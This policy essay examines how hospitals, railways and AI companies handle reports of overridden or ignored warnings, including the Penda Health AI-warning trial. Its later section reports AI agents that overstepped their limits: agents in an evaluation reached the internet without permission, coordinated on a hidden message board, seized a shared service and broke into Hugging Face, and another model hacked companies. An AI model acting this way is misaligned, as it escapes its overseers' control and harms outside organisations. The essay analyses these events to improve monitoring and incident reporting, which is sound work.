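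Override reports are unusually easy to check, because the log records whether the reported colleague closed the warning. Selective reports are harder to detect. If a nurse names one doctor for closing a warning unread, and nine out of ten doctors do the same, her report is accurate but wrongly suggests that he is unusual. The person who receives the report should compare the doctor's record with his colleagues' before passing anything on, and should remove both the doctor's and the nurse's names.

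The promise of no discipline should also cover anyone named in a report, as Norfolk Southern's agreement does, so that staff have little to gain by using reports to harm colleagues. Complaints about bullying or suspected recklessness need a separate channel, where the accused person can see the allegation and answer it. A hospital may reasonably exclude reports that the author knew were false, but it should require clear proof that the author knew. A doctor who honestly but wrongly reports a model error must get the same protection as one whose report is correct.

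## Acting on reports, and whether it helps

Suppose a review has established that the sepsis warning is nearly always false after surgery. Doctors will go on closing it until somebody changes the model, the display or the way the ward works. The hospital can divide that work into five steps:

| Step | For the sepsis warning |
|---|---|
| Choose an owner | The head of the clinical software team, with 30 days to act |
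| Change or retire the alert | Test a separate threshold for surgical patients on past cases, then introduce it |
| Change the workflow or training | Send high scores to a second person at night |
| Tell the reporter | Explain what the review found, what will change and when |
| Check whether the pattern stops | Count false warnings and late treatments for six months |

### Choosing an owner and a remedy

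The owner needs the authority to make the change, which review teams often lack. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that the peer review teams at American railways could sometimes produce a sign or a job aid, but needed other departments' help to change an operating rule. Managers at some railways wanted details of budget and risk before they agreed to a change, but most team members had ordinary railway jobs and had neither the time nor the skills to supply those details. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, reported that nobody in the scheme's four original pilots had decided who should make the business case for a correction.

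Metro-North, a passenger railway in the New York area, hired a manager to connect the review team with the rest of the company. The manager works in the operations department, close to the people who can make changes, and analyses data for the team but takes no part in its decisions. A hospital could give a similar job to a doctor or pharmacist who knows the wards and can get a meeting with the software team.

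The easiest remedy is often a message to staff. Multer and colleagues classified 232 corrections that railways made after close-call reports. Of these, 43.5 percent were administrative, such as changes to procedures, training and supervision, and 27.2 percent were measures such as signs, job aids and messages. Only 15.5 percent were engineering changes, such as safer equipment or software, and 13.8 percent concerned workers' behaviour. The railways rarely tracked results, so nobody knows which kind worked best. But a memo telling doctors to read every sepsis warning would leave the false warnings in place, and doctors who joined the hospital later would never see it.

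Some alerts only need to reach a different person. Rubins and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 comments on alerts and found that 14 percent came from users who thought the alert should have gone to someone else. Other alerts suit some hospitals but not others. One of their alerts prompted doctors to restore a patient's missing "primary team". A user at a small community hospital complained, and the software team discovered that the hospital did not assign patients to such teams. With the support of the hospital's leaders, they turned the alert off only at that hospital.

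The hospital should choose its measures of success before making the change. Otherwise it can mistake a return to normal for an effect of the change, because hospitals tend to act after a bad spell. If a ward normally has four late sepsis treatments a quarter and acts after a quarter with nine, the next quarter will probably look better whatever the ward does.

### Retiring an alert that is occasionally vital

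Suppose an alert about a dangerous drug interaction appears 1,000 times a year and is right five times. Retiring it would spare doctors 995 pointless interruptions, and they might read other alerts more carefully. But without the alert, any of the five patients who were in real danger could die.

To decide this, the hospital needs to know not only the share of false alerts but also whether doctors act on the five true ones, and whether a pharmacist would catch the danger anyway. If doctors override four of the five, the alert in its present form protects at most one patient a year. The other four patients are in just as much danger, which is a reason to redesign the alert.

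Narrowing an alert is usually safer than removing it. At the Alabama hospital where clinicians overrode almost every drug-allergy alert, 70 percent of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before. The hospital could suppress the alert for patients who had taken the drug safely since the allergy was recorded, and keep it for everyone else. It could also send alerts that are rarely correct to a pharmacist instead of interrupting the doctor.

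Before retiring an alert, the hospital can hide it from staff while the software keeps running it in the background, then check whether staff caught the true cases without it. The test has to run long enough to include some true cases. With five a year, a two-month test would contain none about 43 percent of the time. Old records would supply more cases, but they show what happened when doctors could see the alert.

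Hiding a warning also has risks. In the Penda Health study described below, a patient died after the software had raised red warnings that the clinician could not see. If the danger could be fatal, someone such as a pharmacist should read the hidden alerts every day and call the ward when one is right.

### Telling the reporter what happened

Rubins and colleagues' teams try to answer everyone who comments through the feedback button, explaining what they found and what they are doing about it. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback to hospital staff who report incidents as rare.

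Staff say that hearing nothing back discourages them from reporting. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, an interview study in South African public hospitals, a doctor said there was little motivation to fill in the forms without knowing whether they did any good. A hospital risk manager in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* said that staff report more when they see action and may report less otherwise.

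These interviews show what people believe about feedback, not how much it changes their behaviour. At two sites in the railway pilots, the share of surveyed workers willing to report rose from about half to 83 percent. At a third, where the railway made fewer corrections, it fell from 82 to 62 percent. Of those unwilling to report there, 55 percent said it was too much bother, 29 percent feared punishment and 23 percent thought nothing would change. Better feedback would address the last concern but probably not the other two.

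To measure the effect of feedback alone, a hospital could send personal replies to reporters on randomly chosen wards and a general newsletter to reporters on the other wards, then compare how many people in each group report again.

### The Penda Health study

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to get clinicians to act on warnings from a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which paid for it and made the model, GPT-4o.

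The tool, AI Consult, checked the patient's record whenever the clinician finished an important part of it. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could ignore. A red warning appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. She could then leave her decision as it was or change it, in which case the model checked the record again.

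Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last output on any part of it was red. Like an override rate, this figure does not show why clinicians left a warning unresolved.

Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The study included 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. For those without access, the software ran in "shadow mode", where the model assessed each visit and Penda stored the results without showing them to the clinicians. Penda could therefore calculate a left-in-red rate for both groups.

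At the start, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool became too slow when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and changed the model's instructions so that it stopped calling for tests the clinics could not do.

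In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic gave weekly coaching, and training sessions used real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning. Penda also told each clinician with access her left-in-red rate and which tenth of her colleagues she ranked in. The rate dropped to 20 percent among clinicians with access and stayed at 40 percent among those without.

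Clinicians with the tool also learned to avoid triggering the warnings. The share of their visits in which the model's first output included a red rating fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the share in the other group stayed between 45 and 50 percent.

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with access, relative to those without:

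| Type of error | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Because Penda assigned clinicians at random, this is good evidence that the tool, together with the support around it, reduced the errors that physicians could find in the records. It is weaker evidence that coaching or rankings helped, because Penda repaired the software, coached the clinicians and ranked them within a few weeks, while they were also gaining practice. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

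The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written. By the end, clinicians with the tool were writing longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. This is most likely for history-taking, where the improvement was largest.

About a week after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 24,000 answers per group to detect a difference that small reliably (with 80 percent power), and Penda had fewer than 8,000.

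Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. In three of the seven, the model had given red or yellow guidance that would probably have averted or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and heeded it. One of the three was about an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. The model had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This happened in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the recommendations.

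In three more of the seven cases, the model failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last case, the model could not have helped because the patient's history or record had gaps. Three of the five reports from the other group involved hidden red warnings that might have prevented the lapse. One concerned a young adult with chest pain, who died.

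Penda's reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm. Twelve reports are far too few to show which group was safer, but they helped to find faults. The infant's case shows why a log has to record whether a warning appeared on the screen as well as whether the model produced one.

### Ranking clinicians by the warnings they heed

Penda's rankings came from the software's log, not from confidential reports, and Korom and colleagues describe coaching and recognition but no discipline. A hospital could use rankings in this way without breaking a promise not to punish reporters. Managers would break the spirit of that promise if they used the rankings to decide pay or contracts, or if a doctor's rank fell because she had reported ignoring a warning.

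Even a private ranking can be unfair. Somebody is always in the bottom tenth, however good the whole group is, and chance affects rankings just as it affects counts of missed warnings. Penda's clinicians typically had about 35 visits a week in the study. A clinician whose underlying left-in-red rate was 20 percent could easily score 13 percent one week and 27 percent the next, so a ranking needs several weeks of data.

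The ranking also seems to have had the least effect on the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, where Penda most needed it. At the start, one clinician in ten had a rate of 20 percent or lower, and by the end one in ten had a rate of zero. But among those with the highest rates, early progress partly reversed. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool. Some may instead have had good reasons to disagree with it, which a coach could learn by asking.

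A rate of zero is not necessarily a good result, because red warnings can be wrong. When the model's final output on treatment was red, the physicians found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits. For diagnosis the figure was 46 percent, so more than half of those red outputs did not correspond to an error the physicians recognised. For tests, they found errors in 29 percent of visits left in red and 31 percent of visits left in green, which means that a red output was no guide to whether the clinician had chosen the right tests. (The physicians often disagreed with one another too, so their ratings are an imperfect standard.)

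Clinicians can improve their figures by obeying wrong warnings, as they can with override rates. One clinician complained that the tool showed red when they prescribed injections, even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

A target based on the left-in-red rate can reward worse decisions. Suppose a clinician receives 100 red warnings in separate visits, and 60 are right. If she follows them all, her rate for those visits is zero, but she makes 40 unnecessary or harmful changes. If she follows only the 60 correct warnings, she makes no mistakes, but her rate is 40 percent.

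There is little sign that this did widespread damage at Penda. None of the specific types of error that physicians looked for was more common in the AI group, and errors fell overall. But clinicians may have learned to satisfy the model in ways that did not help patients. Ratings by the language model GPT-4.1 showed 21.5 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7 percent fewer. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, as a possible explanation.

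A hospital could still use the left-in-red rate to decide whom to coach, but base its target on how often clinicians respond correctly to red warnings. Reviewers could measure this by checking a sample of warnings, giving equal credit for heeding a right one and rejecting a wrong one. A button marked "I disagree", with space for a reason, would make correct rejections easier to recognise and help the software team see which warnings to fix.

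### What the railway pilots achieved

A reporting programme can persuade more people to report, lead to local corrections, or reduce harm, but achieving one does not guarantee the next. The American railway scheme has the most detailed evidence on all three. Ranney and colleagues followed pilots at parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak for about five years each, but did not say which site belonged to which railway.

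All four sites received reports and made corrections. Site 1, for example, added a camera to a rail yard and fitted reflective markers that made the position of switches easier to see. The results for derailments were as follows:

| Site | Change in derailments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those due to human factors fell 41% | A similar site at the same railway: up 9%, not significant |
| 2 | Those due to damaged switches were 30% lower in months when staff reported such damage | Earlier years, and months with no such reports |
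| 3 | Derailments in yards fell 20%, not significant | None |
| 4 | All derailments fell 32% | Areas of the railway outside the scheme: down 40% |

Derailments at Site 4 fell by 32 percent, but they fell even more where there was no scheme, which shows why a comparison matters. Site 4 also received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Many had little detail, and Ranney and colleagues concluded that some workers were reporting mainly to avoid discipline. Trust was also poor, and one worker lost six months' work over an offence related to his report.

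The best evidence of reduced harm comes from Site 1, but it is not conclusive. Before the corrections, Site 1 had 4.85 derailments per 100,000 cars moved, more than twice the comparison site's 2.15, so it had more room to improve and may have been in an unusually bad period. It was also running another safety programme. Differences in management are a less likely explanation, because both sites reported to the same senior manager.

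At Site 2, the evaluators adjusted for snowfall, but they divided the months into high and low use of the scheme after learning how it had been used, and those months may have differed in other ways. Injuries there were also 18 percent lower while the site was making injury-related corrections, but injury rates did not improve at Sites 3 and 4.

Staff at Site 2 explained convincingly how reporting could have prevented derailments. A train that runs through a switch set against it can damage the switch, and the next train may derail. To avoid punishment, crews used to try repairing the switch themselves, sometimes badly. Once the scheme protected them, they told their managers, who sent qualified staff. This helped before any team had analysed the report. Similarly, if a doctor can safely admit that she closed a sepsis warning an hour ago without reading it, her colleagues have a chance to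 examine the patient.

Site 3 held 39 percent fewer disciplinary hearings, which saved an estimated $890,000. The drop is weak evidence that safety improved, because the scheme itself protected workers from discipline. Ranney and colleagues rejected another measure, the number of train drivers who lost their certification, for the same reason.

Later evaluations have not strengthened the case. Multer and colleagues report that railways in the scheme sometimes, but not consistently, had lower accident rates than others, and they could not account for other differences between the railways. Only one of the railways they studied formally tracked its reports, corrections and safety results. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2026 evaluation of a pilot at a freight railway covered how the pilot worked in its first nine months and did not measure accidents.

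### Reviews of hospital reporting

Hospitals have used incident reports for longer, but the evidence that they help is no better. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed the research and found that reporting had helped improve how hospitals deliver care. They found little evidence that it identified hazards better than other methods, such as reviewing patients' records.

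There is no strong evidence on how to achieve even the first step, getting more people to report. *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, a Cochrane review of medical research, found only four studies of attempts to increase reporting. Two showed a significant increase, but all four had weaknesses in their methods, and the review drew no conclusions for practice.

A trial in Los Angeles may provide better evidence. It randomly assigns 20 hospital units to usual care or to a programme designed by Seferian and colleagues. In the programme, a unit's nurses help choose one medication problem, learn to write more informative reports and report that problem for three months. Investigators then interview nurses, agree on a plan with the unit's leaders and tell the nurses what they found. Early tests on three units showed that the programme was practical and that nurses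 liked it, but could not show whether it prevented errors. Because the trial tests the programme as a whole, even a clear success would not show how much the feedback contributed.

### Designs that can show cause and effect

To test whether its scheme reduces harm, a hospital could introduce it to every ward in stages, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. If random assignment is impossible, the hospital can follow similar wards with and without the scheme for a long period before and after it starts. This is weaker, because the wards may differ in unmeasured ways, but it would reveal a general improvement like the one at Site 4.

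Assigning whole wards is usually better than assigning individual doctors, because doctors share patients and learn from each other. At Penda, where clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side, one clinician said that colleagues without it had also begun to write better notes. Such spillover makes a tool look less effective than it is.

To measure harm, reviewers who don't know which wards have the scheme should check a random sample of patients' records, not count reports.

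Testing whether acting on reports reduces serious harm takes a large study because such harm is rare. Suppose a hospital treats 10 percent of septic patients too late and hopes to reduce this to 7 percent. It would need about 1,350 septic patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and more to allow for differences between wards. A ward that treats 50 such patients a year would take 27 years to supply one group, so several hospitals would have to run the study together.

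## Reporting inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI also use it to make decisions. Their engineers work with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as running commands or changing files. Their safety staff rely on software that watches those agents and raises alerts. Several kinds of event in this work deserve a report:

- An employee approves an agent's action although the software has marked it as risky. This is an override.
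- A reviewer closes a monitoring alert without examining it. This is an ignored warning.
- A manager overrules a colleague who wants to stop a test. The warning comes from a person, but it often rests on something a monitoring system has shown.

Most overrides and ignored warnings do no harm. For example, an engineer may let an agent delete a folder and then find that a backup exists. An overruled objection is probably the hardest to report, because the reporter must describe a decision by a manager who may control her promotion. The person who receives such reports should therefore work outside that manager's department.

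### Approving what an agent asks to do

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run it examined from the July 2026 break-in described below. But a flagged action can still go ahead if the user approves it out of habit, and OpenAI's technical report gives no figure for how often users approve the actions they are asked to confirm.

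An approval rate alone would have the same weakness as an override rate, because it would not show whether the requests users refused were the dangerous ones.

A company could check how carefully users read requests by adding a few harmless test requests that they ought to refuse, after telling staff that it does this. It could also publish how many requests each user receives in a day, since someone who answers 200 will probably read them less carefully than someone who answers five.

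### Early signs before the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were acting on their own, so the break-in itself was not an AI-assisted decision. But OpenAI's staff had decided how to respond to several earlier signs, which the company describes in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

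| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say whom the team told |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | Responders traced it to a test; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of a shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and repaired weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
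| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

Responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and these accounts do not show that anyone closed an alert unread. The 27 June decision is the closest to an override, because staff examined a warning and let the test continue. The accounts do not describe a manager overruling an objection or an employee keeping quiet out of fear, so a promise of confidentiality might not have changed the outcome.

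The clearer failure was in passing information on. Responders knew by 27 June that agents were using a message board, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. They had the weaknesses repaired and the tests restarted without knowing that agents were working together. OpenAI also does not say whether the team that noticed the problem in May wrote it down.

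A single person or team that received all such observations might have connected them. The rule suggested earlier for hospitals, a joint review after three similar events within 30 days, would have failed here because the first sign came about 40 days before the alert of 5 July. A rule requiring a review after a single event when the plausible harm is severe would have worked better. For an AI developer, an agent reaching an off-limits network could count as such an event.

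The June decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI, which says only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Staff may also have had too much to monitor. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

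OpenAI is now writing rules on which events staff must escalate and who may stop a test. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June test continued because staff did not think it had to stop, but under the new rule they would need evidence that the alert was false.

The rule could still fail through alert fatigue. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, tired staff may avoid a pause by calling new ones false without much checking. OpenAI could guard against this by recording the evidence for each dismissal and having someone else review a sample.

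### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

Hugging Face later helped draft the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. They belong to an alliance of more than 120 organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. The Linux Foundation published the draft in August 2026 as a request for comments, so it was not yet a working channel.

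The draft invites AI developers, organisations that use their models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. According to Axios, members would agree to report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. A company could not avoid reporting by explaining that its agent had treated the situation as a simulation.

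Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate" and give an update on repairs within 90 days. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on Monday 20 July. If the deadlines had run from that day, the confidential report would have been due on 24 July, the preliminary public report on 19 August and the update on 18 October. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August.

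The exchange would analyse the confidential reports for recurring failures and publish general lessons. The Linux Foundation suggests the lessons could include tests and detection rules that any organisation could adopt.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent, which monitors everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. But an agent's log, like flight data, doesn't include people's reasons, such as why on-call staff let a test continue. SAFE's reviews would cover "human operations" as well as the technology, so investigators could ask the staff. However, the events Axios lists don't include alerts that someone dismissed without consequences, and SAFE might never hear of them.

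### California's law and the US guidance

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

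Laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the period to 72 hours. They use essentially the same definition, so the shorter deadline does not affect events that fall outside it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised that reporting thresholds should match the policy's goal. California's threshold suits the goal of learning about emergencies, but it will bring in little information that helps developers learn from minor events.

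SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious safety concerns. This could help someone whose manager has overruled her. A reviewer who closed an alert without reading it is less likely to use the channel, because he may not think of that as a serious concern. Anonymity may also be hard to protect in an AI company, because only a handful of people may know about a particular test.

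The US government's guidance covers many more events. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

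By these definitions, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in May would probably have counted as an incident on its own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives a milder example from Anthropic. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real website.

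Human approval can make it unclear whether an event is a control incident. An action is "uninstructed" if the operator did not direct the agent to take it. If an engineer clicks "approve" on a dangerous request, her company could argue that she directed the action, so the event might not count. A company's own reporting scheme should record such events anyway.

The guidance recommends that companies score the severity of incidents and near misses and set up channels for outsiders to report problems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also calls for executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. At OpenAI, an executive's approval of the 7 July restart would have added little unless someone had first told the executive about the message board.

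The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. A company's log should therefore record whether a person or a model closed each alert.

| | SAFE draft | SB 53 | October 2026 guidance |
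|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Open for comment in August 2026 | Law in force | Voluntary |
| Who reports | Member organisations | Frontier developers | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents |
| Recipient | The exchange and affected organisations | State authorities | Affected parties, government and the public |
| Near misses | Some | No | Yes |
| First deadline | Four business days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No legal deadline |
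| July break-in | Covered | Not covered, according to officials | Covered |

### Immunity for a pilot and for a company

The main disagreement is whether companies will disclose enough if reporting is voluntary and protected, or the law has to compel them. The two sides are partly discussing different activities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notices to an authority. Voluntary schemes suit exchanging knowledge better than they suit formal notices.

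A useful report says candidly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this account would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Without legal protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to keep it short and vague. SAFE offers no such protection, and its supporters are relying on the information-sharing habit that already exists in cybersecurity.

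The case for mandatory reporting starts with how companies have behaved when reporting was voluntary. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and did so through a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and disclosed this only when a newspaper asked for comment.

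Supporters of voluntary schemes often cite the aviation model, in which pilots who report an inadvertent violation can avoid a penalty. In a comment on CircleID, the reader Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would make the same offer to AI companies. There are good reasons to treat companies differently from pilots. A pilot's violation is usually one person's momentary mistake. A company decides over months how to isolate its agents, how many people watch them and when to restart a test, so it is harder to call the result inadvertent. A company that no longer feared a fine would also have less reason to spend money preventing the next incident.

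The terms of the pilots' waiver would not transfer easily either. A pilot who has used it to avoid a penalty may have to wait five years to qualify again, which is reasonable for someone who rarely makes a mistake. A company that runs thousands of agents could use up its waiver in a week.

Protection for companies has a precedent, however. Norfolk Southern's agreement protects both the railway and its employees from civil enforcement, except over injuries or costly accidents. A similar rule for AI could have protected OpenAI if it had reported the signs it saw in May and June, but it would not have covered the break-in itself.

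Flores also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without anyone's report, while outsiders can rarely see inside an AI company. This matters because immunity is most useful where outsiders are likely to discover what a company conceals. Suppose an incident could bring a $50 million penalty and reporting it would cost $8 million in legal fees and lost business even with full immunity. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out, silence costs $5 million on average, and a company that considers only money will say nothing. At 50%, silence costs $25 million on average and reporting is cheaper. Without immunity, reporting would cost $58 million, so the company would stay silent in either case.

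GovAI combines both approaches. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and governments would require more reliable ways of identifying which agent was responsible for an action. Developers would also have to plan repairs, which would then be checked, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. GovAI recommends piloting legal protection for early, candid reports before it is widely adopted.

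The investigation of the July break-in shows why it matters who sets its terms. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, so the report does not explain why staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

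METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not depend on an invitation. METR has called for deeper inquiries, which could take weeks or months, into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

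A legal duty to report can also discourage reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some organisations a reason not to report. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also want the duty to extend beyond developers, who cannot observe what happens when other people run models that anyone can download.

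Much of the argument about immunity concerns companies, but the on-call employee who dismisses an alert is much more like the pilot. A law could forbid her employer to discipline her over an honest report while leaving the company open to fines and lawsuits. This would encourage her to speak without excusing the company for how it set up the test. The company would still have its own reasons to keep her report from outsiders.

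### An independent public recipient

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who reported himself to NASA, argues on CircleID that SAFE copies the aviation system's confidentiality but has no public, non-commercial body to receive reports. Under the draft, participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". The draft proposes independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings, but a group of companies could still share an interest in defining incidents narrowly or delaying an embarrassing report.

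Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented and limited in time. A company could correct errors in a finding and point out real dangers in publishing it, but would not make the final decision. He thinks public-interest institutions such as the OECD and United Nations bodies should help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to the confidential reports.

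Accascina also argues that this should not wait until the exchange is running, because by then its early members will have settled the categories and working habits. He compares it with the body that coordinates internet domain names. The US government began the process of giving up its supervisory role there in 1998 and finished only in 2016. In his view, the system worked for those nearly 20 years but lacked international legitimacy.

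A national body could start sooner. The October guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Of the three, NIST is the closest to NASA's role because it sets standards and does not fine companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. But a company might hesitate to send NIST a candid report if it expected other agencies to read it, and foreign developers might not send one at all. NIST would have to state in advance who could see a report and whether a regulator or a court could obtain it.
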